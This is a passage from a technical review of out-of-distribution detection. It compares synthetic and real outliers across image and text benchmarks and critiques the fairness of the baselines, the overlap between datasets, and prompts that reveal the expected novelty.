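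But to keep the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues assumed that every method would draw on the outlier distribution behind their own synthetic images, which is apparently Gaussian noise, so none of them, including the three rivals, used real photographs as outliers. The low scores support this reading. On CIFAR-100, DivOE did worse than the 79.7% average achieved by using an ordinary classifier's top probability. This fits earlier experiments, which found noise to be a poor source of outliers.

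A better comparison is possible because Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of network as the OpenOOD benchmark and many of the same test sets. Their top-probability baseline on CIFAR-100 also matches the OpenOOD figures exactly for both near and far novelty. Averaging their scores over the shared test sets gives these results:

| Training | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far |
|---|---|---|
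| Confidence Amendment | 92.6 / 96.9% | 81.1 / 85.9% |
| Outlier exposure with real images | 94.8 / 96.0% | 88.3 / 81.4% |

Real outliers worked better on near novelty and synthetic outliers on far novelty, the same pattern as with NPOS on ImageNet-200. However, the methods compared differ in more than their outliers, because Confidence Amendment trains a separate network for detection.

### BootOOD and the OpenOOD scores

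*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) designs its synthetic outliers for near novelty. It trains a classifier until the vectors of each class form a tight cluster, then blends vectors from two different classes and treats the blend as an outlier. In the earlier VOS experiments, blends of familiar objects made detection much worse. BootOOD trains a small additional network to place the blends closer to the center of all the classes than familiar examples, rather than training the classifier to be unsure about the blends.

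Geometry makes this easy. In the ideal case, the class means all lie at the same distance $m$ from the overall center, with equal angles between them. If $C$ is the number of classes, the cosine of that angle is $\cos\theta = -1/(C-1)$. A blend of two class means, with share $\lambda$ from the first, has the squared distance

$$m^2\big[1 - 2\lambda(1-\lambda)(1-\cos\theta)\big]$$

With 100 classes and an equal blend, the distance is about $0.70\,m$, so the blends start out closer to the center. Training can then widen the gap without moving them to a completely different part of the space.

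Wang and colleagues followed the OpenOOD protocol, with ResNet-18 and three runs. The table compares their AUROC on near novelty with the OpenOOD results.

| Familiar data | No outliers, top probability | BootOOD, top probability | BootOOD, best score | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 89.2% | 92.4% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 82.3% | 83.1% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 84.8% |

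BootOOD beat the baseline by 1 to 2 points on every dataset when both used the same novelty score, and it needed no outside images. Real outliers still did better on all three datasets, although by less than a point on ImageNet-200.

Wang and colleagues say that BootOOD beats every method that uses real outliers, including outlier exposure, on CIFAR-100. That claim is hard to reconcile with the OpenOOD figure of 88.3%. The BootOOD paper's comparison table also lists identical NPOS scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, presumably because of a copying error.

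The "best score" column also needs caution, because Wang and colleagues chose a different novelty score for each dataset. On CIFAR-10 they used the length of the feature vector, which gave an AUROC of 43.1% on CIFAR-100, worse than chance. They say they chose each score using only familiar validation images, but measuring how well a score separates familiar from novel inputs requires novel inputs too. For all three datasets, the chosen score also had the highest test AUROC.

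### Outliers made by damaging training images

The widest comparison dates from 2026. Regmi, in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, tested several kinds of outliers on six tasks, with a new method called ASCOOD among them. It takes a training image $x$ and computes how each pixel affects the logit $z_c$ of the correct class, then adds a large multiple of the result:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}$$

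The gradient is largest on the object, so in a picture of a bird on a lake, the change destroys the bird but leaves most of the lake. The change also tends to make the classifier more confident that the bird is there, which makes the image a difficult outlier. The classifier then learns to assign equal probability to every class for the damaged image, as in outlier exposure. ASCOOD also rescales every feature vector to a fixed length, which limits how confident the classifier can become.

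In two of the tasks, the novelties are types of aircraft or car held out from training. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the classifier can rely on misleading cues, such as a water background for waterbirds, that also appear in the novel images. The CIFAR test sets contain mostly far novelty. The table gives the AUROC.

| Familiar data | No outliers | VOS | NPOS | Outlier exposure, real images | MixOE, real images | ASCOOD |
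|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 80.5% | 85.4% | 72.0% | 82.9% | 83.5% | 89.8% |
| Cars | 87.1% | 86.4% | 56.0% | 85.6% | 90.2% | 91.9% |
| Waterbirds | 77.2% | 78.7% | 89.0% | 92.6% | 88.1% | 97.5% |
| CelebA (faces) | 82.5% | 82.6% | 82.1% | 70.2% | 74.3% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.5% | 81.4% | 84.1% | 86.8% | 74.9% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 92.0% | 93.5% | 92.8% | 90.1% | 98.3% |

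On every task, ASCOOD beat both methods that use real outliers, but the older synthetic methods did not. For example, outlier exposure with real images beat both VOS and NPOS on Waterbirds and CIFAR-100, and NPOS did badly on aircraft and cars.

The real outliers were poorly suited to several of these tasks. Regmi used photographs of scenes as outliers for the aircraft and car classifiers, and photographs of cars for Waterbirds. A classifier can learn little from either set about an unfamiliar type of aircraft or an empty lake. ASCOOD's outliers keep the background and remove the bird, so they almost exactly match the novelty in the Waterbirds test. Real photographs of lakes and forests without birds would have been a fairer comparison. The Waterbirds result is good evidence that outliers should match the expected novelty, but it only weakly supports choosing synthetic outliers over real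 ones.

ASCOOD also changes the features, which outlier exposure does not. Regmi also reports results for a version without this change. Comparing that version with outlier exposure comes close to a direct test of the outliers, because both methods train toward uniform probabilities on ordinary features. Its AUROC was 88.7% on aircraft and 90.2% on cars, so most of the advantage over outlier exposure remained. Its FPR95 was 55.2% on aircraft, compared with 56.8% for real outliers, and 54.9% on cars, compared with 60.3%. The aircraft gap in FPR95 is well within the variation between runs.

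The way ASCOOD damages the images matters too. When Regmi subtracted the gradient instead of adding it, the AUROC fell to 83.6% on aircraft and 86.3% on cars. Shuffling the object's pixels gave 83.9% and 85.4%. Both kinds of synthetic outlier came from the same training images as ASCOOD's, but they were only about as good as the real scene photographs.

### Weak baselines, overlapping data and different networks

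Researchers usually spend more effort on their own method than on its rivals, and this can decide the result of a comparison. In Dream-OOD's comparison, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the detector trained with real images wrongly accepted 54.3% of novel images, while Dream-OOD accepted 40.3%. Yao and colleagues, who were developing a method for real outliers, reported only 19.5% for ordinary outlier exposure on the same familiar data. The two papers used different outliers and test sets, so the gap between 54.3% and 19.5% does not prove that Du and colleagues trained their baseline poorly. But their result shows an advantage over only one particular use of real data, which may not have been a very strong one.

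Outlier exposure also gave different results in the experiments by Regmi and by Zhang and colleagues, although both trained ResNet-18 with similar procedures. On CIFAR-100, Regmi's five test sets are the four far sets from OpenOOD plus iSUN. The extra set explains the small difference between their scores without outliers, but not the difference with real outliers, where Regmi reports 86.8% and Zhang and colleagues report 81.4%. To produce that difference, the AUROC on iSUN would have to be above 100%, which is impossible. On CIFAR-10, Regmi's score for outlier exposure was lower, at 92.8% compared with 96.0%. The choice of real outliers, the training details or chance must therefore have changed the scores by several points, about as much as many of the claimed improvements.

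Overlap between training outliers and test novelties can favor either real or synthetic outliers. The scenes Regmi used as outliers for aircraft and cars come from SUN, a collection that is also one of the far test sets for those tasks. Unless the two uses involve different kinds of scene, real outliers have an unfair advantage on that test set. This does not affect the table above because it covers only the held-out aircraft and cars. Generated images are harder to check for overlap because they come without reliable labels. Dream-OOD never directs its generator to produce a lake or a brick wall, but nothing in the method prevents the generator from producing one.

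The base network can matter more than the outliers. Tao and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 5.8% for NPOS, using a network that started as CLIP. When Du and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 with NPOS, also on 100 ImageNet classes, the FPR95 was 44.0%, and the AUROC was slightly lower than that obtained from the top probability of a classifier trained without outliers. CLIP had already been trained on a huge collection of captioned images, which probably included many of the objects that count as novel in these tests. Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP detected far novelty substantially better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier, even with no further training. A synthetic method that starts from CLIP may therefore perform well partly because CLIP was trained on real images of the supposedly novel objects.

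## Which novel inputs synthetic outliers prepare a model for

Different synthetic methods can sample outliers from different regions, and a detector can learn about more than the region its outliers come from. Synthetic outliers therefore do not necessarily stay close to the training data or prepare a model only for near novelty, as is often claimed.

### How widely the outliers spread

Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that VOS and NPOS sample too narrowly around the training data. Their own method, HamOS, also works with feature vectors, scaled to length 1, but it computes each outlier from the previous one, so a chain of outliers can travel away from its starting point. For two neighboring classes $u$ and $v$, it rates a point $z$ by

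$$P(z) = \frac{\lVert z - z_{u(k)}\rVert_2 + \lVert z - z_{v(k)}\rVert_2}{2}$$

Here $z_{u(k)}$ and $z_{v(k)}$ are the $k$-th nearest training vectors to $z$ in each class. A point at distances of 0.6 and 0.8 from them has a rating of 0.7, and a higher rating means that the point is less like either class. Each chain develops as follows:

1. It starts at the midpoint between the two class means, where the rating is low.
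2. The algorithm gives the point a random push and moves it in small steps, steering it toward higher ratings.
3. It nearly always accepts the end point as a new outlier, but rejects it if it looks much more like a familiar class than the midpoint did.
4. The next round starts from the accepted point.

Li and Zhang compared methods by plotting the novelty scores of their synthetic outliers. The HamOS outliers had a wider range of scores and a larger variance. A map of the features also suggested that VOS can put outliers inside familiar clusters and that NPOS outliers can bunch together. Some of the spread comes from the design of HamOS, which chooses outliers for their distance from the training data. A wide range of scores also doesn't necessarily mean a wide range of content, because nobody can tell from a vector whether it represents an unusual dog or a brick wall.

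The detection results are more informative because comparing HamOS with CIDER comes close to isolating the effect of the outliers. HamOS normally uses the same loss as CIDER, which makes classes compact without any outliers. The table gives the average AUROC over five test sets of digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, all far from CIFAR.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| CIDER (no outliers) | 95.8% | 81.8% |
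| VOS | 91.4% | 81.4% |
| NPOS | 96.6% | 81.0% |
| HamOS | 97.1% | 83.6% |

Outliers that start between familiar classes therefore improved detection of far novelty, though by less than 2 points.

### ARES: moving away from the training data

Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, accept the first half of the common claim. They argue that outliers computed from the training data end up near its boundary and have too little in common with real novel inputs, so their method tries to get as far from the data as possible. It has four stages:

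1. **Escape.** ARES blends training images with fractals, which are intricate patterns unrelated to any class, and sometimes also rotates the images or alters their colors. The results keep their class labels.
2. **Expansion.** It blends the feature vectors of pairs of these altered images.
3. **Estimation.** It fits a single Gaussian to all the blends, whatever their class, and uses the least likely points as outliers.
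4. **Divergence.** It trains the network to give the outliers different energies from the altered images.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, ARES had an average FPR95 of 8.6% over five far test sets, compared with 32.3% for VOS. The largest improvement was on textures, where the FPR95 was 4.3% for ARES and 46.0% for VOS. ARES trained for 500 passes through the data and most of the other methods for 100, but with 100 passes its average was still 13.5%. Plots of the features and energies suggest that VOS did worse because many of its outliers lay inside the familiar classes and had energies closer to those of familiar images than to those of house numbers.

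These results support the idea that outliers should lie outside the neighborhood of the training data, but the test of the separate stages gives less clear evidence. Removing the fractals raised the FPR95 on one set of scene photographs from 6.0% to 11.3%. Removing the Expansion stage raised it only to 7.1%, and removing the Estimation stage only to 6.8%. These two increases are no larger than the differences between the paper's results for the full method on that test set, which range from 4.8% to 6.1%.

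Jung and colleagues attribute the effect of the fractals to distance. But the fractals also alter the images the classifier uses to learn its ordinary task. ARES does this with PixMix, a technique already known to improve novelty detection. Removing the fractals removes both effects, so this experiment cannot separate them.

### BOOD: crossing the boundary between classes

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, aim for a region that ARES tries to leave. Like Dream-OOD, their method puts images and class names into one space and decodes new vectors with Stable Diffusion. It differs in how it chooses the vectors:

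1. For each training vector, count how many small steps it takes to change the classifier's prediction, with each step going in the direction that most increases the classification loss.
2. Keep the vectors that need the fewest steps.
3. Move each of them until the prediction changes, then a little farther.
4. Decode the result into an image and train on it as an outlier.

Liao and colleagues tried zero to five extra steps after the prediction changed, and two worked best. With too few steps, the vector may still be too close to the familiar data, and with too many, it may move into another familiar class. The second risk arises because the method finds the boundary between two familiar classes rather than between familiar and novel inputs, so a vector that starts among cats may end up among dogs.

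With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the choice of vector made an enormous difference:

| Vectors decoded into outlier images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Training vectors near a boundary, unchanged | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| Random training vectors, moved across a boundary | 44.3% | 89.8% |
| Training vectors near a boundary, moved across it | 10.7% | 97.4% |

An AUROC of 7.8% means that the detector almost always ranked familiar images as more novel than the test novelties. Training should produce this result if the "outliers" are really pictures of familiar things. Moving the outliers a short distance across the boundary changed them from the worst in the table to the best.

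The test sets were house numbers, textures and scenes, so outliers very close to the familiar classes again helped with far novelty. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, BOOD wrongly accepted 5.4% of house numbers, compared with 58.8% for Dream-OOD. The advantage was much smaller with 100 ImageNet classes, where average FPR95 was 35.4% for BOOD and 38.8% for Dream-OOD. BOOD's success on CIFAR-100 may therefore depend on something specific to that setting.

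### GOOD: a mixture of distances

*GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) deliberately varies how far its outliers are from the training data. It gives Stable Diffusion a prompt that names a familiar class. As Stable Diffusion removes noise, GOOD repeatedly adjusts the image to raise either its energy or the distance between its features and those of the training images. Small adjustments to a picture of a hen might distort its comb and feathers, while large ones change the style and the scene.

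Gao and colleagues argue that outliers too close to the training data are indistinguishable from it, and that outliers too far away are so easy to reject that the detector can draw a loose boundary. They generated 23,000 images using 25 combinations of settings for the energy adjustments and seven strengths for the distance adjustments, rather than looking for one ideal strength. Their use of varied strengths agrees with the earlier finding by Hendrycks and colleagues that a detector needs more than difficult outliers.

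With 100 ImageNet classes as the familiar data, the generated images reduced the average FPR95 from 48.7% to 30.8% when the detector used the ordinary energy score. The paper's main result, 17.7%, also depends on a new score that combines energy with feature distance. The method sets the balance between the two by comparing the distances for the whole test set with those for familiar images. A detector that must score inputs one at a time cannot make this comparison, so 30.8% is the fairer measure of the outliers' effect.

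Because every version in this comparison used a range of strengths, the results show that the images helped, but not that mixing distances worked better than choosing one good distance.

### How far is too far

Dream-OOD creates outliers by adding random noise to the vectors of isolated training images. Du and colleagues varied how far these outliers were from the familiar data by testing noise variances from 0.02 to 0.06, and also 0.2. As the variance grew, pictures based on jellyfish and ladybugs looked less like those animals. Moderate variances worked best, while a variance of 0.2 produced outliers too far from the familiar data to help the network learn a tight boundary around it.

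The earlier ImageNet result, in which pictures of 900 other classes gave a lower AUROC than no outliers at all, seems to support the same conclusion. But the same kind of comparison on CIFAR-100 had a different result:

| Outliers from Stable Diffusion | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 80.2% | 77.1% |
| Names of other classes | 49.9% | 85.9% |
| Vectors halfway between two class names | 43.4% | 87.1% |
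| Class names with random noise | 45.3% | 88.8% |
| Dream-OOD boundary samples | 40.3% | 90.2% |

Here the other class names raised AUROC by almost 9 points. Boundary samples added about 4 more, so closeness helped, but most of the gain did not depend on it.

The other classes are not all distant outliers either. ImageNet has over 100 dog breeds, so if a classifier is trained on some of them, many of its outliers would be other breeds, which are similar to its training data. The Dream-OOD samples come from sparse parts of the classifier's feature space, whereas a picture of an unfamiliar dog breed may land in the middle of a familiar class.

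### Near outliers that helped with far novelty

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, separate two kinds of closeness. They call an image near if it looks like the training data but does not show any of the training classes. To produce such images, they trained a GAN whose generator minimizes

$$\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big) + \lambda_p\, d\big(x, G(z)\big) - \lambda_s\, I\big(G(z)\big)$$

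averaged over random vectors $z$ and training images $x$. The first term is the usual GAN loss, and $d$ measures how different two images look. The last term, $I$, measures disagreement among several classifiers. It is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions.

Suppose one classifier gives a picture a 100% probability of showing a cat and another gives it a 100% probability of showing a dog. Their average prediction is 50% for each class, which has an entropy of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Each separate prediction has an entropy of zero, so $I$ is 0.69. If both classifiers instead give 50% to each class, $I$ is zero. The measure is therefore higher for images that the classifiers disagree about than for images that all of them classify with similar uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues also discarded generated images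 with too little or too much disagreement. The remaining images were often unrecognizable because they contained patches of familiar objects in a strange order.

They then trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with outlier exposure, using three alternative outlier sets. They used Tiny ImageNet only for testing. The table gives the AUROC for one of their two networks, a ResNet-50.

| Training outliers | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
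|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 79.0% | 81.0% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 80.0% | Not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.1% | Not tested | 83.0% |
| Generated near outliers | 84.4% | 81.7% | 87.0% |

The generated images were the best outliers on every test set, and the gain was largest on house numbers, which are far from CIFAR-100. The other network, a Wide ResNet, showed the same pattern, gaining 5.8 points on house numbers and 3.8 on each of the test sets near CIFAR-100. This contradicts the claim that outliers close to the training data help only with novel inputs that are also close to that data.

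However, the real outliers in this comparison were weak. CIFAR-10 and the house numbers have ten classes each, and earlier experiments had shown that both were limited as outlier sets. A large and varied web collection might have done better than the generated images, so the result is better evidence of how far the benefit of near outliers extends than of whether they can replace real ones.

### Unusual objects in street scenes

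A more practical test of transfer is whether generated objects prepare a driving system for real obstacles. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* describes SynOE-OD, which adds generated objects to real street photographs instead of sampling near the training data. ChatGPT listed objects that would be unusual in a street, such as animals and household items, and Stable Diffusion painted them into the photographs, either over a familiar object or on an empty stretch of road.

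A second model, Grounding DINO, checked each picture and drew a tighter box around the intended object if it was there. If Stable Diffusion had painted another car instead of, for example, a penguin, the method restored the original picture and label. If no object had appeared, it deleted the box. The main training set had 15,604 inserted objects among 82,197 familiar ones, and the detector learned "novel object" as one extra class.

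The table compares SynOE-OD with VOS and with a detector trained only on familiar objects. Every box from this last detector counts as a novel object, whatever its label. Each entry gives the share of real novel objects found and the number of false detections.

| Training | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects only | 25.5%; 144 | 60.9%; 6,772 | 28.7%; 3,932 |
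| VOS | 2.9%; 17 | 39.8%; 2,359 | 17.3%; 921 |
| SynOE-OD | 85.2%; 471 | 57.3%; 1,222 | 64.6%; 2,565 |

The inserted objects prepared the detector well for obstacles on the road but slightly reduced its accuracy on familiar objects. VOS did badly, probably mainly because its outliers teach the detector to classify boxes it has already drawn, and a detector trained only on familiar objects often draws no box around a strange one. SynOE-OD trains the detector to find the object as well as label it. The distance of VOS's outliers from the training data is probably a smaller factor.

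A detector can learn to notice strange objects and still depend on where and how they appear, as the weaker transfer to RoadAnomaly shows. RoadAnomaly's pictures come from the web, so their viewpoints and object sizes differ from those in photographs taken from a car. Some show dense groups, such as a flock of sheep, whereas the training pictures had at most three inserted objects. SynOE-OD found slightly fewer of RoadAnomaly's strange objects than the detector trained only on familiar ones, although it made less than a fifth as many false detections.

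Because of the overlap in object types, the scores cover both new types and types the detector trained on. They are strong evidence that generated objects can teach a detector to find real ones, but weaker evidence that this works for objects nobody would have thought to list.

### Why feature-space outliers can do better on far novelty

The evidence on the common claim is mixed. ARES fits it, because its outliers, which moved away from the training data, worked much better on far test sets than those from VOS. HamOS, BOOD and the generated near outliers contradict it, and so does the OpenOOD result for NPOS on ImageNet-200, where only the detection of far novelty improved.

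One explanation is that the network extrapolates from nearby outliers to inputs farther away. Li and Zhang measured the angle between the features of familiar and novel images. Averaged over five far test sets, it was 59° with CIDER, 71° with NPOS and 79° with HamOS. Training on synthetic outliers apparently pushed the features of real novel images away from those of the familiar classes, even though the outliers were not made to resemble the novel images. Such extrapolation is not guaranteed, since the density-ratio example showed that even an ideal detector trained on boundary outliers can accept inputs beyond them.

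Extrapolation does not explain why near novelty would improve less. The likely reason is that "near" can mean similar in content or close in feature space. A dog is similar to a cat in content, but its features may fall where VOS and NPOS avoid putting outliers. A brick wall is far from both in content, but it may have few of the features of any class and so land in the empty space between clusters, where methods such as HamOS put many outliers. Synthetic outliers close to the training data in feature space can therefore prepare a model better for the wall than for the dog.

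Some far test sets are also easy. The table gives the FPR95 figures Du and colleagues reported for two of their test sets, with 100 ImageNet classes as the familiar data.

| Method | Plants | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers, energy score | 32.5% | 63.8% |
| No outliers, distance to nearest training features | 28.7% | 12.9% |
| NPOS | 53.8% | 9.0% |
| Dream-OOD | 24.1% | 54.0% |

NPOS seems to detect textures much better than the energy score does. But an ordinary classifier did nearly as well when inputs were scored by their distance to the training features. Gao and colleagues likewise found that textures are easier to separate by feature distance, while plants and scenes are easier to separate by energy. Much of the NPOS result on textures may therefore come from compact features rather than from its synthetic outliers.

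This cannot fully explain the results, because with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the same distance score wrongly accepted 81.1% of house-number images, compared with 11.1% for NPOS.

The resemblance between OpenOOD's real outliers and its near test sets explains why real outliers led on near novelty. It doesn't explain why NPOS scored below the baseline there, because neither NPOS nor the baseline used real outliers.

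Extrapolation probably explains some of the gain on far novelty, and easy test sets inflate that gain. The common claim is therefore a poor general rule. More accurately, synthetic outliers help with novel inputs whose features fall in regions the network has been trained to reject, and similarity of content does not reliably predict which inputs those are.

### Why no fixed test set measures the unexpected

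Mukhoti and colleagues point out that the set of possible novel inputs is infinite and that researchers have no agreed measure of how near a dataset is to the training data. Any benchmark therefore covers only a small selection of novel inputs, and a detector's average score depends on which datasets the designers chose. On CIFAR-100, BOOD wrongly accepted 0.2% of the scenes in iSUN but 40.6% of those in Places365, and its average over five test sets was 10.7%. If a second set as hard as Places365 replaced iSUN, the average would rise to 18.7% without any change to the detector.

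One proposal is to generate the test images from the training data, so that developers may not need a separate novel dataset for testing. The evidence offered is that networks that did better on the generated images generally also did better on the usual test sets. This agreement shows that the two kinds of test rank networks similarly, but not that either represents what a deployed model will encounter.

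A better approach is to keep whole kinds of novelty out of training. The 2026 time-series benchmark mentioned earlier trains detectors with near outliers and tests them on far ones, then does the reverse. A detector that does well in both directions has learned something that carries over to an unseen group of datasets. But researchers chose both groups, and a detector that succeeds on one omitted kind of novelty may still fail on another.

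Outliers made with Stable Diffusion come from a model whose training images probably include lakes, brick walls and most other things in the usual test sets, even if the classifier's training images do not. Good results on these test sets therefore do not show how the detector would respond to something absent from both models' training data.

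## Outliers written by language models

Developers can ask a large language model for specific kinds of outliers, such as movie reviews, in a written prompt, which they cannot do with VOS. This control creates a problem for experiments, because researchers who know the test novelty can describe it to the generator in advance.

### One stage for near novelty, two for far

Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, compared real and synthetic text directly. In their method, the language model Llama 3 70B writes the outliers in one of two ways:

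- **Near novelty.** The prompt includes examples of familiar texts and requests texts of a different kind. One stage is enough because near novelty comes from the same general domain as the examples.
- **Far novelty.** Familiar examples would be poor models for a different domain. The language model therefore first writes a few samples from a description alone, then uses them as examples for the rest.

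A filter removes invalid, repetitive, very short and very long texts. Abbas and colleagues then train a smaller language model, Llama-2 13B, to choose among three labels. For online comments, the labels are "not toxic", "toxic" and an extra label for unknown inputs. They train a separate classifier for each kind of novelty, usually on 6,000 texts.

The comparison model had the same design and a similar number of outliers, but its outliers were real examples from the dataset used for testing. The training and test examples were different texts of the same kind.

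### Real and synthetic text on the same tests

The familiar data came from two collections. Civil Comments contains reader comments from news websites. BeaverTails contains questions to a chatbot and its answers, sorted by type of harm. The familiar part of BeaverTails covers non-violent unethical behavior such as lying and cheating. The table gives the FPR95, which is the false positive rate when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar texts. The "no outliers" column shows the best of four scores computed from an ordinary classifier.

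| Familiar data | Novel data | No outliers | Real outliers | Synthetic outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Math problems (GSM8K) | 96.36% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Civil Comments | Python problems (MBPP) | 80.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Civil Comments | Movie reviews (SST-2) | 61.89% | 0.055% | 10.16% |
| Civil Comments | Statements about minorities (ToxiGen) | 83.83% | 4.79% | 12.66% |
| BeaverTails | Math problems | 24.49% | 0.23% | 0.00% |
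| BeaverTails | Python problems | 34.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| BeaverTails | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.71% | 22.00% | 55.78% |
| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.67% | 50.56% | 66.38% |

Synthetic outliers matched real ones on far novelty but did worse on near novelty, as in several of the image comparisons. On the near sets with Civil Comments, they still produced 84% of the improvement from real outliers on movie reviews and 90% on ToxiGen. With BeaverTails, the figures were only 50% and 62%.

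The BeaverTails categories are hard to separate even with real data, partly because a question can fit more than one. For example, a question about lying to obtain drugs could count as familiar or novel. The extra label also reduced accuracy on the original task. An ordinary classifier classified 83.5% of the familiar BeaverTails texts correctly. With outliers about sex, drugs and weapons, this fell to 73.5% when the outliers were real and 68.9% when they were synthetic.

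Developers can avoid this loss by leaving the original classifier unchanged and training a second model only to detect novelty. When Abbas and colleagues tried this on Civil Comments, accuracy stayed at 92.0%, and the FPR95 was 8.1% on movie reviews and 14.5% on ToxiGen, close to the results in the table.

Some of the missed texts would also do little harm in practice. The classifier gave 145 ToxiGen statements an ordinary label instead of "unknown", but 111 of those labels correctly described the statement as toxic or not toxic. A content moderator might not mind that the classifier didn't flag these 111 statements as outliers.

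### Far novelty without outliers

Comparison with the "no outliers" column makes the perfect scores on math and Python problems look more impressive than they are. All four scores in that column depend on the classifier's outputs, and Abbas and colleagues did not test one based on distances between texts in the model's internal representation.

*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) did test such scores, using LLaMA-7B, an earlier model of the same family, with no outliers and no further training. With movie reviews as the familiar data and unrelated text collections as the novel data, a distance score had an FPR95 of 0%, compared with 31.8% for the top probability and 93.0% for energy. The datasets differ from those in the table, so distances might not have separated news comments from math problems equally well. But synthetic outliers may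 have been unnecessary for the tests on which they did best.

The distance score performed worse on near novelty. When half of a banking assistant's request types were familiar and half novel, the score's FPR95 was 56.8% with LLaMA-7B and 25.5% with LLaMA-65B, the largest model.

The way a detector computes distance also matters. A common method averages the vectors for all the words in a text, which can hide the unusual ones. *AP-OOD* instead learns which words to emphasize. In a test without outliers, on a model trained to summarize BBC news, the FPR95 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail was 92.2% with averaging and 12.9% with AP-OOD. On an English–French translation task, however, AP-OOD's average FPR95 was 70.4%, so better distances do not remove the need for outliers on every task.

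### A filter for a reward model

Abbas and colleagues also applied their method to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so developers can train it to give better ones. The reward model they used picked the better of two answers 98% of the time for ordinary chat but only 58% of the time for reasoning tasks. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a developer would want to ignore the model's scores on reasoning tasks.

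An additional layer, added to an unchanged reward model and trained to recognize math and code, sorted 95.20% of texts correctly with real outliers and 94.80% with synthetic ones. This is a useful application, but math and code differ plainly from ordinary chat, so the result adds to the evidence on far novelty rather than near novelty.

### When abstaining reduces mistakes

In another experiment, Abbas and colleagues let a classifier abstain on some inputs. They mixed familiar and near-novel texts, ranked them with a novelty score, removed those ranked most novel, and measured the classifier's error rate on the rest. The metric is this error rate averaged over every possible share of removed texts, and lower is better.

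With Civil Comments as the familiar data, the detector trained on synthetic outliers had the lowest average error. Its error was 0.119 on ToxiGen, compared with 0.159 for the best score without outliers, and 0.092 on movie reviews, compared with 0.133. When the developer removed a fifth of all texts in the ToxiGen test, this detector caught 60% of the novel ones, while DICE, a score based on the classifier's most important weights, caught 34%.

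With BeaverTails, the classifier's top probability did slightly better than the synthetic detector, at 0.167 compared with 0.173 on one near set and 0.143 compared with 0.155 on the other, even though it caught fewer novel texts. On the set about sex, drugs and weapons, it had caught 27% of the novel texts when a fifth of all texts had been removed, compared with 44% for the synthetic detector.

Abbas and colleagues explain that filtering by top probability mistakenly removed many familiar texts on which the classifier had low confidence. But removing them helps a developer who wants fewer errors, because they are the familiar texts the classifier is most likely to get wrong. A better novelty detector is therefore not always a better guide to when a model should abstain. The experiment did not include a detector trained with real outliers.

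### An unusually strong rival

The model trained with real outliers had an advantage that developers rarely have, because its training outliers came from the same dataset as its test novelties. This breaks the rule about keeping the two apart, which Abbas and colleagues acknowledge by calling the setting ideal. Ordinary auxiliary data, such as Wikipedia or a web corpus, would contain few texts like the hateful statements in ToxiGen and would probably prepare the detector less well.

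The near-novelty gaps in the table therefore measure how far synthetic outliers fall short of real examples of the exact novelty in the test. They do not show that using a large general text collection would beat using synthetic outliers, because Abbas and colleagues did not test that.

### How much the prompts reveal

The synthetic model also had help. The appendix to the paper prints the prompts, and each one describes the novelty in the corresponding test:

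| Test novelty | What the prompt specified |
|---|---|
| Math problems | Word problems with a person or other subject and numbers, followed by a step-by-step solution with the final answer after "####" |
| Python problems | Problems for entry-level programmers on programming fundamentals and the standard library, with the solution inside a function or class |
| Movie reviews | Movie reviews, each positive or negative |
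| ToxiGen | Toxic and harmless statements about minorities, without slurs or swearing, with 11 groups named |
| BeaverTails | Questions and harmful answers in the named categories, with detailed topics such as laughing gas and rhinoceros horn |

Some of these details nearly specify the dataset. GSM8K marks its final answers with "####", and the BeaverTails classifier receives both the question and the answer, so it could in principle recognize the math problems by this marker alone. The Python prompt closely follows the paper's description of MBPP. ToxiGen consists of statements about 13 minority groups and emphasizes subtle toxicity, which the prompt also requests.

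The prompts contain no examples from the test sets, so the generator had to write realistic texts of each kind. But only someone who knew what novelty to expect could have written these prompts. The results show that generated texts can often replace real ones when a developer can name the expected kind of novelty. The results provide much less evidence about inputs that nobody anticipated.

Even the choice between one and two stages requires the developer to know whether the novelty will be near or far. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) describes the same dependence for images. Its method gives familiar images to a language model that also accepts pictures, and asks it to propose outliers. This suits near novelty, but for far novelty the proposals stayed too close to the familiar images. In that case, the method instead starts from text alone, generates pictures of the proposed outliers, and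 uses the pictures to refine the proposals.

### Adding more kinds of synthetic text

One experiment by Abbas and colleagues comes closer to testing unanticipated novelty. They trained one detector with ToxiGen-style outliers, a second with math problems added, and a third with both math and Python problems added. They tested each detector on all three kinds of novelty, separately and together, and did the same with real outliers.

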